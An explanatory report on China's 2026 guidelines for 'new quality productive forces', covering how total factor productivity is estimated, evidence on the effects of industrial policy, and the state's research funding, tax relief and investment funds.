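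Although the guidelines are full of warnings, they also change the list of emerging industries considerably. The Central Committee's 2025 recommendations named new energy, new materials, aerospace and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. The guidelines add smart electric vehicles and robots, among others, although electric vehicles were one of the fields that provinces had rushed into. They move the low-altitude economy to a separate sentence, which requires "healthy and orderly" development and puts safety first. The NDRC official did not explain these changes, and they follow no obvious single logic. The planners may have wanted to slow a field with unsolved safety problems while reassuring people in one that already employs a great many.

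The new rule on research tasks has a clearer purpose. Chinese officials have long complained that science and the economy are "two skins" that do not stick together. In the People's Daily version of the interview, the NDRC official said that past reforms worked mainly from the supply side, by asking researchers to turn their results into products. The guidelines put more weight on demand. They say that when the state plans a major engineering project, it should commission the research the project needs. For example, a railway builder who needs a better bearing would define the problem before anyone applied for a grant. This is the most substantial new idea among the eight passages, and the official singled it out as a change of approach.

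Three of the "four relationships" restate balances that have appeared in Party documents for years. Only the pairing of quality with industry is specific to new quality productive forces, and it corrects the same misreading that Xi tried to correct in May 2024.

The ideas behind the accountability clause predate 2026. Xi had warned against bubbles, and the 2024 resolution had already strictly banned unlawful favours to investors. In 2026 the leadership linked the two, so an official who abuses policy in the name of new quality productive forces and causes heavy losses can expect punishment. This changes the incentives a little, because officials whose plants failed could previously defend themselves by saying they had acted out of enthusiasm for Xi's idea.

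The coordination arrangement also appears to be new. Neither the 2024 resolution nor the 2025 recommendations gave two named offices the job of monitoring and evaluating the campaign across regions. The NDRC was already the leading ministry in practice, since one of its deputy heads, Xiangli Bin, presented the June 2025 report. Working with the Party's economic office should make it easier for the NDRC to contradict a provincial Party secretary, who outranks most NDRC officials.

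The additions are mostly about how the leadership steers the provinces. It had largely settled its plans for research and finance by the summer of 2024, and by October 2026 it had learned how provinces behave when told to carry them out.

### Made in China 2025

The obvious ancestor of this policy is Made in China 2025, the manufacturing plan that the State Council issued in May 2015. It named ten priority sectors, and the guidelines still favour at least six of them: information technology, robots, aerospace, new-energy vehicles, new materials and biomedicine. Shipbuilding was also on the 2015 list, but the guidelines now place it among the traditional industries that companies should upgrade. The worry about foreign suppliers has also continued. In 2015 the State Council wanted Chinese producers to supply 40 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025.

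Later in 2015, an expert committee published a technical roadmap that went further and set market-share targets for Chinese producers, sector by sector. For instance, Chinese brands were to have more than 80 per cent of the home market for new-energy vehicles by 2025. Foreign governments and companies took such figures as proof that China meant to push foreign companies out, and the United States cited the plan in its trade case against China in 2018. Chinese officials then largely stopped using the plan's name.

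The October 2026 guidelines contain no market-share targets for Chinese companies, at home or abroad. They are much broader than the 2015 plan, with measures on farming, services, energy, university pay and data ownership. They carry the Central Committee's name as well as the State Council's.

There are two plausible reasons for leaving out market-share targets. First, a published target could be used as evidence by anyone who wants to impose tariffs. Second, a target would have conflicted with the TFP criterion, because a company can win market share by selling at a loss with a local government's help, which the guidelines condemn. The text doesn't show which reason counted for more.

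The leadership still wants to replace foreign products. The guidelines retain policies that help makers of new Chinese equipment find their first customers, and the 2025 recommendations call for supply chains that are more "self-supporting". Chinese suppliers can also gain market share without an official target. Liu cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that their share of the country's AI chip market would rise from 13 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, in large part because of American export restrictions.

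## How would success be measured?

The October guidelines make a "substantial" rise in total factor productivity (TFP) the core mark of success. This is a better goal than the market-share targets of 2015, but it is much harder to check than those targets, which required only sales figures. China seldom publishes an official TFP figure, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping's focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy*, so anyone judging the campaign has to rely on economists' estimates, which disagree widely.

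### How economists calculate it

The usual starting point is a simple model of how an economy turns inputs into output:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads), L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is a number between 0 and 1. If capital grows by 1 per cent and nothing else changes, output grows by about α per cent. Economists often set α equal to capital's share of national income, assuming that owners of capital earn roughly what their capital adds to output.

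Nobody can observe A directly, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln Y = ln A + α ln K + (1−α) ln L

A small change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change. Subtracting last year's equation from this year's and rearranging therefore gives:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1−α) × labour growth

TFP growth is what remains after this subtraction. It includes new technology, but also better management, less waste and any errors in the statistics. The economist Arnold Harberger liked the example of a clothing boss who got 20 per cent more out of the seamstresses by playing background music. The workers and machines were the same, so the whole increase counted as TFP growth, although it involved no patents.

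Two invented years show how the formula works, with α at 0.5.

| Per cent | Steady year | Investment surge |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Capital growth | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Labour growth | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Capital's part (0.5 × capital growth) | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Labour's part (0.5 × labour growth) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **TFP growth** | **2.25** | **1.25** |

In the surge, capital grows three points faster, which should add 1.5 points to output growth but adds only 0.5. TFP growth is therefore one point lower, so the policy fails by its own test, even though most governors would be pleased with the faster output growth.

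New factories can lower TFP temporarily because they count as capital as soon as they open but may need years to reach full production. TFP recovers if output catches up. One bad year is therefore weak evidence of failure, but five in a row would be hard to explain this way.

The steady year resembles China in 2024. Output grew by 5.0 per cent and employment fell by 0.8 per cent, according to *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025) from The Conference Board, a business research group in New York. The capital stock grew by 6.6 per cent, according to an OECD series in CEIC's *China GDP*. With α at 0.5, these figures give TFP growth of 2.1 per cent. The Conference Board's own estimate is lower, at 1.5 per cent, partly because it also subtracts the effect of a more skilled workforce.

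### China's record

The most widely cited estimates come from the Penn World Table, a database maintained by economists at the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. FRED publishes its index for China as *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China*, and the growth rates below are calculated from that index. Brandt et al. (2022) made another estimate in a study of China's slowdown. The most pessimistic estimate comes from a lecture by Harry Wu, an economist at Peking University, translated in The East is Read's *Harry X. Wu warns declining Total Factor Productivity drags down China's economy*.

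| TFP growth, per cent a year | Before or around the 2008 crisis | After it | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | 2.1 (2000–07) | 0.9 (2011–19) | 0.8 (2020–23) |
| Penn World Table 11.0, from FRED | 4.0 (2000–10) | 2.5 (2010–19) | 1.7 (2019–23) |
| Brandt et al. | 3.1 (2000–09) | 1.1 (2010–19) | – |
| Wu, in The East is Read | 2.1 (2001–07) | −2.0 (2008–12) | below zero (2013–23) |

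In all of them, TFP grew more slowly after the financial crisis than before it. They differ on how much more slowly, and on whether it has grown at all since.

Much of the disagreement is about output. The Economist compared the tenth version of the Penn World Table, from 2021, with the eleventh, from October 2025. In the older version, China's TFP shrank between 2009 and 2019, and China ranked 83rd of 118 countries. In the newer one, TFP grew by 2.3 per cent a year over the same period, and China ranked sixth. The estimates of inputs had hardly changed, but the editors had replaced Wu's adjusted output series with China's official one, a change that the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025) called "noteworthy".

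Wu estimates industrial output from the physical quantities of more than a hundred goods, such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth. For services such as education, finance and health care, Wu assumes that output per worker does not grow, while the official figures imply that it grows by 5 to 6 per cent a year. Robert Inklaar, one of the Penn World Table's editors, objects that physical quantities capture less and less as industry becomes more sophisticated. He also counts at least seven economies in which output per service worker has grown by more than 2 per cent a year. Zero seems too low for a country where people do so much of their banking by phone, but 5 to 6 per cent would be extraordinary by international standards, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

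Doubts about the official figures have grown recently. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* puts growth in 2025 at 2.5 to 3.0 per cent, about half the official rate. Any error in output growth changes estimated TFP growth by the same number of percentage points. If output in the hypothetical steady year grew by 2.75 per cent instead of 5, TFP growth would be zero. The effect on the real estimate would be a bit smaller, because Rhodium mainly disputes the investment figures, and if China invested less than it reported, its capital also grew more slowly.

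Differences in output figures cannot explain the whole gap, however. The Conference Board uses growth figures close to the official ones, averaging 7.4 per cent a year for 2011–19, but still puts TFP growth at 0.9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent in the new Penn World Table. Most of that difference must come from the estimates of inputs. The Conference Board attributes 6.2 points of annual growth in those years to capital. Economists estimate a country's capital stock from past investment, and they have to decide how fast machines wear out, how to treat housing and how to adjust for prices.

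The result also depends on α. In the steady year, TFP growth is 2.9 per cent with an α of 0.4 and 1.6 per cent with an α of 0.6. In the surge year, it is 2.2 and 0.3 per cent, so α matters more when capital grows fast, as it has in China. But at both values, TFP growth is lower in the surge year than in the steady year.

About 1 per cent a year seems the most defensible figure for the 2010s, since the Conference Board and Brandt et al. both give estimates close to it. They probably rely on much of the same official data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

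The safest way to judge the campaign is to track one method's results over time, because any constant bias then cancels out. Anyone who switched from the old Penn World Table to the new one in 2025 would see a very large improvement that came only from the change of dataset. The Conference Board estimates that TFP grew by 1.1 per cent in 2023 and 1.5 per cent in 2024, and forecasts growth of 1.1 per cent for 2025. These rates are slightly higher than in the 2010s, but they cover only three years, all before the guidelines.

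TFP's *share* of growth would be a misleading substitute. By the Conference Board's figures, the share rose from 21 per cent in 2000–07 to 31 per cent in 2024, although TFP growth slowed. The share rose because capital's contribution fell even more than TFP's.

### Why TFP cannot grade a governor

The Conference Board puts China's yearly productivity growth at −0.5 per cent for 2020, 3.6 for 2021, −1.2 for 2022 and 1.1 for 2023. Engineers' abilities do not change that much from year to year. When a lockdown closes a factory, its machines still count as capital, so measured productivity falls, and it jumps when the factory reopens. An official who took office at the end of 2020 would have looked very successful for a year because of this rebound.

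A province is harder to measure than the country because capital, workers and income cross its borders. If a company runs a plant in Anhui but books the income at its Shanghai headquarters, the statistics count the capital in Anhui and the output in Shanghai.

Local officials also supply many of the figures. If they overstate output growth by one percentage point, 5 per cent becomes 6, an increase of a fifth, while TFP growth of 2.25 per cent becomes 3.25, an increase of nearly half. A governor could similarly inflate TFP growth by under-reporting investment.

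Timing makes the incentives worse. A laboratory or a power line adds to capital immediately but to output only later, perhaps after the governor has moved to another post. If promotion depended on this year's TFP, cancelling both would improve the governor's chances.

Total factor productivity is therefore useful for judging the country's progress over five or ten years, but it is close to useless for assessing a provincial official's work in a single year. The guidelines tell officials to have a "correct" view of achievement, a Party phrase that discourages projects done for show. But a superior who wants to apply that standard still needs some evidence by which to judge an official's work.

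### What officials count instead

In practice, superiors look at what they can count, mainly research spending, patents and the output of high-tech industries. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, for example, called for research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year and for 12 high-value patents per 10,000 people.

An official target treats higher research spending as a success, but that spending is a cost, and it lowers TFP unless output rises enough to pay for it. *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* (Xia, 2026), written for the Spanish bank BBVA, reports that China's research spending rose from 2.08 per cent of GDP in 2013 to 2.65 per cent in 2023, yet productivity growth slowed in 21 of 31 branches of manufacturing between the first and second halves of that decade. The research was not necessarily wasted, because growth might have slowed even more without it.

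A company can increase its patent count by splitting one invention into several applications. The statistics bureau's monthly figure for high-tech output includes everything made by factories in industries listed as high-tech, even factories the country did not need.

The guidelines correct some of this for researchers, though there is no comparable rule for governors. They call for scientists' evaluations to depend less on the projects, papers and prizes they collect. They also call for users to assess research results, and for reviewers to check what a project has achieved in practice before signing it off.

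Output per worker needs no estimate of capital, but it is not a measure of efficiency, and Wu complains that China's statistical system has long misread it as one. A second machine for every worker raises output per worker even if the machine stands idle half the time. In the invented example, output per worker grows by about 5.5 per cent in the steady year and 6 per cent in the surge, so the surge wrongly appears better.

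Real figures can mislead in the same way. Xia calculates that output per worker rose by 44.5 per cent from 2013 to 2018 and by 43.8 per cent from 2018 to 2023, and takes this as evidence of resilience. But TFP growth in the new Penn World Table slowed from 14.0 to 9.6 per cent between the same two periods, and Xia warns that output per worker does not capture over-investment. The 43.8 per cent also looks too high. The Conference Board's figures for 2020 to 2023 add up to only about 23 per cent, so output per worker would have had to rise by 17 per cent in 2019 alone.

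### Indices of the concept

Chinese academics have tried to fill the gap with indices of new quality productive forces, which they have used in a great many papers. They usually take Marx's three elements as headings and choose provincial statistics for each. Years of schooling might go under labourers, robots and broadband connections under means of labour, and energy use under objects of labour. Patents can go under almost any heading. The researchers then rescale each series, often so that the weakest province scores 0 and the strongest 1, and calculate a weighted sum.

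The weights rarely come from evidence about productivity. A popular technique, the entropy method, gives the most weight to the series that varies most between provinces. For each series, it calculates e = −Σ p ln p / ln n, where n is the number of provinces and p is each province's share of the total. The value of e is 1 when all shares are equal, and the weight of the series is proportional to 1 − e.

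Suppose three provinces have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the patents, and 40, 33 and 27 per cent of the graduates. The formula gives an e of 0.817 for patents and 0.988 for graduates, so patents get about 94 per cent of the weight and graduates about 6 per cent. Patents get more weight only because they are more concentrated. The calculation does not measure whether they do more for output.

Using the index to test a policy creates a bigger problem. A typical paper might test whether the digital economy promotes new quality productive forces by comparing an index of each. If both indexes include broadband connections, a province that lays more cable scores higher on both, which produces a positive effect simply because of how the indexes were built. Even without shared data, rich coastal provinces would score higher on both because they have more of nearly everything. Comparing each province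 only with its own past helps with this second problem, but doesn't remove the overlap between the indexes.

An unneeded electric-car plant would score very well on such an index because it brings robots, engineers and patents to the province. The index can show where China's research capacity is, but it is weak evidence that a policy works unless researchers also check it against an outcome it doesn't include.

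### Does industrial policy raise productivity?

The guidelines are too recent to have results, but China has supported chosen industries for decades, and economists have studied what happened.

*Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost about 4 per cent of GDP a year. The estimate is based on the accounts of listed companies and the land registry. The paper also uses a model of the economy to estimate the effect on misallocation, meaning capital and labour that would produce more elsewhere. If a cheap loan moves 100 yuan from a bakery, where it would earn 10 yuan a year, to a shipyard where it earns 5, the country produces less with the same capital. The paper estimates that such shifts have lowered China's TFP by about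 1.2 per cent.

That is a loss in the level of TFP, so it does not reduce growth every year. At recent growth rates it equals about one year's progress, a real but fairly modest loss for a policy of this size. This kind of calculation is designed to measure the loss from misallocated resources, not whether subsidised firms or their neighbours learned something useful.

Firm-level studies come closer to answering that question. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, followed Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018. Less productive companies tended to get more subsidies, and subsidies appeared to slow their productivity growth afterwards. Subsidies for research or for upgrading equipment did not help productivity either. *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), reports that direct subsidies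 to these companies grew from $4 billion in 2008 to $29 billion in 2018, and that size was a better predictor than productivity of which companies received them.

Subsidised companies also employed more people, at least for a while. This may explain the poor results, since a local government that wants to protect jobs may pay a company to keep workers it does not need. But that motive also weakens the case that the subsidies caused the poor results, because officials may have given money to companies that were already in trouble and might have done badly anyway. The paper calls its analysis largely descriptive.

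Howell's *Picking winners in China* (2017) dealt with part of this problem by matching subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones. In higher-technology industries, subsidies increased innovation but reduced the firms' economic performance, which is a problem for using patents as a measure of success. A government might accept lower average efficiency if it expected a few of the firms to become great innovators later, but Howell's findings do not support that expectation.

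The best-known evidence of gains comes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who studied medium-sized and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They found that subsidies and tax breaks raised productivity growth when governments gave them to competitive sectors or spread them in ways that encouraged competition. A company has more reason to improve if its rivals also receive help than if it alone is subsidised. The data come from the years when China was catching up fastest, so the gains may be smaller now that more of its companies are close to the technological frontier.

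More recent work also suggests that the form of support matters. Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu built a dataset from millions of policy documents issued between 2000 and 2022. In their data, fiscal and land subsidies were associated with more new firms and more investment, while research support, industrial clusters and equity investment were more strongly associated with productivity growth, according to Stanford FSI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* reports that companies in cities that copied other cities' policies had lower revenue, profits and productivity.

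These are correlations, and the result for research support is hard to reconcile with that of Branstetter and colleagues. The results may differ partly because "research support" covers more than cash for listed companies, such as help for laboratories that many firms use. It is also possible that capable cities both choose better tools and have better companies.

VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* describes research on company tax records from 2009 to 2020 that found cheap credit had two opposing effects. Lending policies moved capital towards sectors where it earned high returns, but they kept weak firms in business within those sectors.

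These studies suggest that giving money to individual companies has a poor record and that support for research and competition has a better one. They do not support the claim that Chinese industrial policy always fails. AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, takes a similar view in its *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026). It attributes over-investment in a few sectors to existing incentives, but says a more disciplined industrial policy could raise productivity.

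The guidelines back clusters, long-term equity funds and stronger competition rules, which fits the more encouraging evidence. They also promise more money for manufacturers that upgrade their equipment, although Branstetter and colleagues found no productivity gain from subsidies for that purpose.

### What TFP leaves out

Defenders of industrial policy can reply that its main benefits go to companies other than the ones subsidised. A subsidised battery maker may train engineers who later work for its rivals, or make batteries cheaper for bus companies. A study of only the battery maker's accounts will miss these spillovers.

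This answers the firm-level studies well, but the national record less well. If the other companies are in China, their gains should appear in China's TFP. Spillovers may have kept the slowdown after 2008 from being worse, but they were not large enough to prevent it. Some gains go abroad, because foreign customers also benefit from cheaper Chinese batteries, and others may take longer to appear than any study has run. IMF staff wrote in February 2026 that China's growth model had brought technological advances and international market share along with "low aggregate returns", so technical success has not guaranteed productivity.

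A stronger reply is that domestic suppliers provide insurance against a foreign cut-off. In a year without a cut-off, TFP reflects the cost of that insurance but not its value. Suppose the policy keeps output 1.2 per cent lower each year than it would otherwise be, in line with the IMF working paper's estimate for TFP. The policy would break even if it prevented a loss of 12 per cent of a year's output once a decade.

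But only some of the support provides this kind of protection. A subsidy for another electric-car maker, for example, does not help replace a chipmaking tool that China cannot buy.

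## How does China plan to gain the core technologies it lacks?

The guidelines deal with gaps like this mainly in their first five measures. In an interview published by Beijing News, the NDRC official who explained the guidelines gave as the reason that China can neither buy core technologies nor get them by asking. Measures 1 and 2 cover basic research for the long run and work on missing technologies now. Measures 3 and 4 cover the state laboratories and companies that will do the work, and measure 5 covers putting the results into use. Later measures set rules for research projects (14), finance (16) and people (18 and 19).

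### From laboratory to factory

Quantum computing illustrates these stages. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it should solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer. Chinese laboratories have built advanced prototypes and companies have started to make the machines, but large-scale uses are still scarce.

| Stage | What has to happen | Measure |
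|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Physicists find out why qubits lose their information | 1 |
| National laboratory | A large team builds a prototype with shared equipment | 3 |
| State project | The government commissions better chips, refrigerators and electronics | 2, 14 |
| Company project | A manufacturer takes over the lead | 4 |
| Trial production | The manufacturer learns to make the same machine repeatedly | 5 |
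| First buyers | A customer risks using it | 2, 5 |
| Stock market | Investors pay for a larger factory | 16 |

Measure 1 provides for both "organised" basic research, in which the state picks weak spots in engineering science and funds teams to work on them, and "free exploration", in which scientists choose their own questions.

The national laboratories are at the top of the state's research system. Below them are the national key laboratories, which the government has recently reorganised. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that more than 250 of these were known from public sources. Under Measure 3, the national laboratories are to organise major state projects and try out new management rules before others do. A 2026 finance ministry notice also lets them import research equipment free of duty and import taxes if China cannot make it well enough or at all. This is a sensible exception to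 self-reliance, because a team designing a Chinese refrigerator for quantum chips may need a foreign one while it works.

Institutions in Shanghai led 81 major national science and technology projects in 2025, according to the city's science authorities. The central budget provided 2.16 billion yuan for these projects, or about 27 million yuan each.

Measure 4 lets a project that a company started itself become a national project if it meets a strategic need. On 21 October, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council went further in separate Opinions, released by Xinhua, on joining science with industry. Where state-funded research has a clear industrial use, a company should in principle lead it. More company experts and venture investors are to sit on the panels that write the calls for proposals, choose the projects and sign them off. Private companies are also to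 get trial access to the National Natural Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research.

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the five-year plan, Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, explains why the leadership keeps returning to this problem. State universities and institutes produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and their researchers have little contact with the companies that could sell the results. Murphy takes the growing emphasis on companies as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse. The emphasis suggests that the leadership considers the problem unsolved, but a change in a plan's wording doesn't show that it is getting worse, which would require evidence from the laboratories.

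Many inventions stall in trial production, because a laboratory can publish a result when one chip in ten works, but a factory needs nearly all of them to work. Measure 5 therefore provides for shared platforms where companies can prove a concept and run a trial line. Xu Guanju, chairman of the chemicals and logistics group Transfar, told People's Daily in March 2026 that biotechnology companies have trouble getting this kind of verification. Xu wanted regulators to let a stable trial line become a production line on the same site. The State Council has also told officials to open real settings such as public services to the testing of new products in 22 fields, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025).

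Few factory managers want to buy the first machine of a new type, because their own production stops if it breaks down. China has had an insurance scheme for this since 2015. The maker insures the machine for the buyer's benefit, and the central government refunds most of the premium. Under the original terms it paid 80 per cent, for premiums of up to 3 per cent of the machine's value. On a machine worth 20 million yuan, the premium could be 600,000 yuan, of which the state paid 480,000 and the maker 120,000. Buyers also often demand a record of past sales, which a new machine cannot have, so officials tell public buyers to treat approved first machines as if they met that condition. Measure 2 only instructs ministries to carry out these existing policies properly.

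At the last stage, measure 16 supports stock-market listings for good technology companies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the DigiChina collection that several Chinese chip designers and AI developers listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong around the turn of 2026. But a listing does not prove that customers want the product. Shares in QuantumCTek, which makes quantum communication equipment, rose about tenfold on their first day in Shanghai in 2020, long before quantum technology had a mass market.

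Quantum computing has reached about the stage of first buyers. In the same People's Daily report, Guo Guoping, chief scientist of the quantum computer maker Origin Quantum, credited the field's rapid progress to long-term state planning and the new nationwide system. But he also asked for a complete chain for turning research into products and for more opportunities to use those products at scale. Measure 5 promises roughly these things, which state planning had evidently not provided by the spring of 2026.

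All these stages need skilled workers as well as physicists. A quantum computer works at temperatures close to absolute zero, so its maker needs technicians who can build and repair refrigerators. Measure 18 tells universities to adjust their subjects to industry's needs and encourages companies to design courses with them. It also supports highly skilled workers who teach part-time at vocational schools. Measure 19 is meant to give industrial workers better career paths, with formal skill grades that let them advance without becoming managers.

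### The new nationwide system

In 1962 the Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to direct the atomic bomb programme. The commission could make ministries, institutes and factories work on one task, an approach Party writers call the "nationwide system". China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

In the new version, the state still chooses targets centrally and pools institutions that might otherwise compete or ignore each other. The main difference is that the resulting products, such as machine tools and quantum computers, must attract many customers who care about price, whereas the bomb had a single customer who cared little about it. The state is a poor judge of what those customers will pay for.

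The October Opinions on science and industry show how officials want to use markets to gain these technologies. A ministry can publish a problem and let teams compete to solve it, a method that the Chinese text compares to taking down a posted notice. It then pays the winning team as it reaches agreed milestones. Users test whether the technology works, and sales show whether the product is good. Murphy points out that the five-year plan also gives leading companies more freedom in state-funded projects to choose the technical route and partners and to decide how to spend the money.

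The guidelines mention the new nationwide system but not the body that chooses its targets, the Central Science and Technology Commission. The Party set up the Commission in 2023 to decide on research strategy, major state projects and the layout of the national laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office. The two offices that the guidelines do name, one of them the NDRC, coordinate the wider campaign. The Commission publishes very little about its work, so outsiders usually cannot tell which projects it rejected or abandoned, and any estimate of the system's success rate is close to guesswork.

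China has had a well-documented success in fusion research. Scientists in Hefei run an experimental reactor called EAST, which uses magnets to hold a very hot gas of charged particles. In 2023 they kept the gas stable in a high-performance state for 403 seconds. By 2025 they had sustained it for more than 1,000 seconds at 100 million degrees, which the National Development and Reform Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) lists as a world record. The report counts EAST among 44 large research facilities that are finished and in operation. The project had a clear aim, one team in charge, and results that were easy to verify by time and temperature. However, EAST is a research success and not yet an industrial one, because it produces no electricity.

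The clearest failure is in computing. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without considering power supply or demand, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina. State-owned companies and government agencies added to the waste by running their own small data centres instead of renting cloud capacity, so scattered sites now compete for the same scarce AI chips. The current five-year plan returns more control over the location of data centres to the central government. Computing power is as much a national priority as fusion, but dozens of governments pursued the same computing target separately and could meet it by building data centres that nobody needed. Strictly speaking, this was a failure of the targets given to local officials, and the nationwide system is supposed to prevent such duplication.

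### Tax relief and research reserves

Most company research is done outside state projects, and the state supports it mainly through the tax system. A company can deduct its research costs from taxable profit like any other cost, and an extra deduction lets it subtract a further percentage of the same spending. The general rate for the extra deduction is now 100 per cent, and makers of chips and machine tools get 120 per cent from 2023 to 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China to Expand R&D Tax Deductions for Tech Firms*.

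Suppose a company spends 10 million yuan on research and has enough profit to use the whole deduction. Recognised high-tech companies pay tax at 15 per cent instead of the standard 25 per cent.

| Extra deduction | Extra amount deducted | Tax saved at 15% | Tax saved at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 million yuan | 1.5 million yuan | 2.5 million yuan |
| 120% | 12 million yuan | 1.8 million yuan | 3.0 million yuan |

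Raising the deduction from 100 to 120 per cent would be worth 300,000 yuan to the high-tech company, or 3 per cent of its research bill. That would help, but it would rarely decide whether a project goes ahead. Oddly, the table also shows that the deduction is worth less to companies that the state favours with a lower tax rate.

On 26 October Science and Technology Daily still gave no figure for the higher rate that the guidelines promise. The day after the guidelines came out, Yicai reported that several tax experts expected a rate of 120 per cent or more for small and medium-sized technology companies. Such companies were also the first to get the earlier increases, to 75 per cent in 2017 and 100 per cent in 2022.

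A company doesn't need high-tech status to claim the deduction, and it can claim for failed projects as well as successful ones. The finance ministry excludes some sectors, such as tobacco, property, hotels and retail. To get the 120 per cent rate, a machine-tool maker must be on an official list. 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), Shanghai's industry commission, gives the conditions: at least 15 per cent of staff must work on developing advanced machine tools, research spending must equal at least 5 per cent of sales, and advanced products must bring in at least 60 per cent of revenue.

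The deduction works least well for young companies. A quantum start-up without profits pays no profit tax, so the deduction only adds to the losses it can set against later profits. Tian Binbin, a tax researcher in Wuhan, told Yicai that such companies should get more years to use their losses. Tian Zhiwei, a public finance scholar in Shanghai, doubted that repeatedly raising the deduction rate would achieve much. He wanted to reward *increases* in research instead, for example with a tax credit for spending above a company's average over the previous three years. This would cost less per additional yuan of research, because the state would pay for less work that companies would have done anyway.

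Some companies make false claims to lower their taxes. A drug company in Tibet claimed that technology it had bought was research it had commissioned, and underpaid its taxes by about 10 million yuan between 2020 and 2023. The tax office recovered about 17 million yuan, including penalties, Yicai reports. A higher rate would make this kind of fraud more profitable.

The extra deduction and related measures saved companies 659.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than the central government's whole science budget for 2025. The half-year figure is probably high because companies settle their annual tax bills in the spring. Even so, a large part of China's public support for research goes to projects that companies choose themselves, rather than through the nationwide system.

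A research reserve is money that a company commits to research in advance, in its own budget, and by itself involves no public money. A notice by 福建省科学技术厅 (2026), Fujian's provincial science department, requires any company leading a provincial research project approved from 2026 onwards to register a reserve, with an annual amount and internal rules approved by its board or managers. This may be little more than paperwork for a private company.

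The reserve could matter more in state-owned companies, whose managers must normally show that they have preserved and increased the value of state assets. Failed research reduces that value on paper, so cautious managers avoid research that might fail. The October Opinions encourage state companies to keep separate accounts for the reserve, exempt it from this test and tolerate mistakes. Another passage, which Xinhua reported, raises the share of spending on joint research with universities that assessors add back to profit. If a company earned 100 million yuan after spending 20 million on such research, and assessors added back the full 20 million, they would grade its managers as if the profit had been 120 million.

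Under "use first, pay later" licensing, a university lets a small company use an invention immediately and collects the fee later. This reduces the company's risk if the invention turns out to be useless, but the university may never get paid. Murphy asks how officials will settle the fees and who owns the patents, which the five-year plan leaves open. The guidelines also leave these questions open, although measure 14 extends scientists' rights to what they invent at work.

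### Patient capital and state funds

A fusion or quantum company may have no income for ten years, so it is a poor fit for bank loans, which suit companies that will soon have steady income. It needs patient capital, which comes from investors who buy shares and wait for a return. Private investors in China have supplied less of this capital than the leadership wants, and measure 16 calls for government funds to take the lead in providing it.

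These funds usually invest alongside others. By the end of 2025, Beijing's eight municipal industry funds had put 25.7 billion yuan into 290 projects and drawn in 129 billion from other investors, according to the city's statistics bureau. That is about five yuan for every yuan of fund money, but some of those investors would surely have invested anyway.

The national funds are larger. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its chip industry fund, with a registered capital of 344 billion yuan. China Daily's *Fresh measures set to help create new growth drivers* (2025) reported that officials announced a national venture capital guidance fund in March 2025. They expected it to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years. Because that figure is money officials expected others to contribute, it isn't comparable to the chip fund's registered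 capital. The venture capital fund is now operating, according to GMT8 Press' *Minister of Science and Technology Yin Hejun* (2026).

Even with a twenty-year horizon, the people who manage public funds may not be patient, because an official who loses state money on a start-up can face an investigation. The October Opinions therefore call for assessment over long periods and for rules that protect fund managers who did their job properly. Without these measures, public funds would tend to choose safe companies that could have raised money elsewhere.

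The central bank has also raised its programme of cheap funding for bank loans to technology and equipment upgrades to 800 billion yuan, GMT8 Press reports. To guide the lending, the science ministry uses data on companies' business and research to rate their innovation and sends the ratings to banks, according to 江苏省科学技术厅's *关于组织开展2026年“创新积分制”企业信息填报工作的通知* (2026), a notice to cities in Jiangsu. The ratings give loan officers a better basis for decisions than a list of fashionable industries. But if they reward patents and research spending, companies will increase both, whether or not their technology improves.

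### How much China spends on research

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, 8.2 per cent more than in 2024, according to the annual bulletin of the statistics bureau and two ministries (国家统计局、科学技术部、财政部, *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报*, 2026). This was 2.80 per cent of GDP. China's share passed the 2.72 per cent average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time, according to the statistics bureau's commentary (刘, *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势*, 2026).

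| Type of research, 2025 | Billion yuan | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: new knowledge without a particular use in view | 283.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Applied: new knowledge for a practical aim | 444.2 | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Experimental development: new or better products and processes | 3,201.2 | 81.5% | 8.4% |

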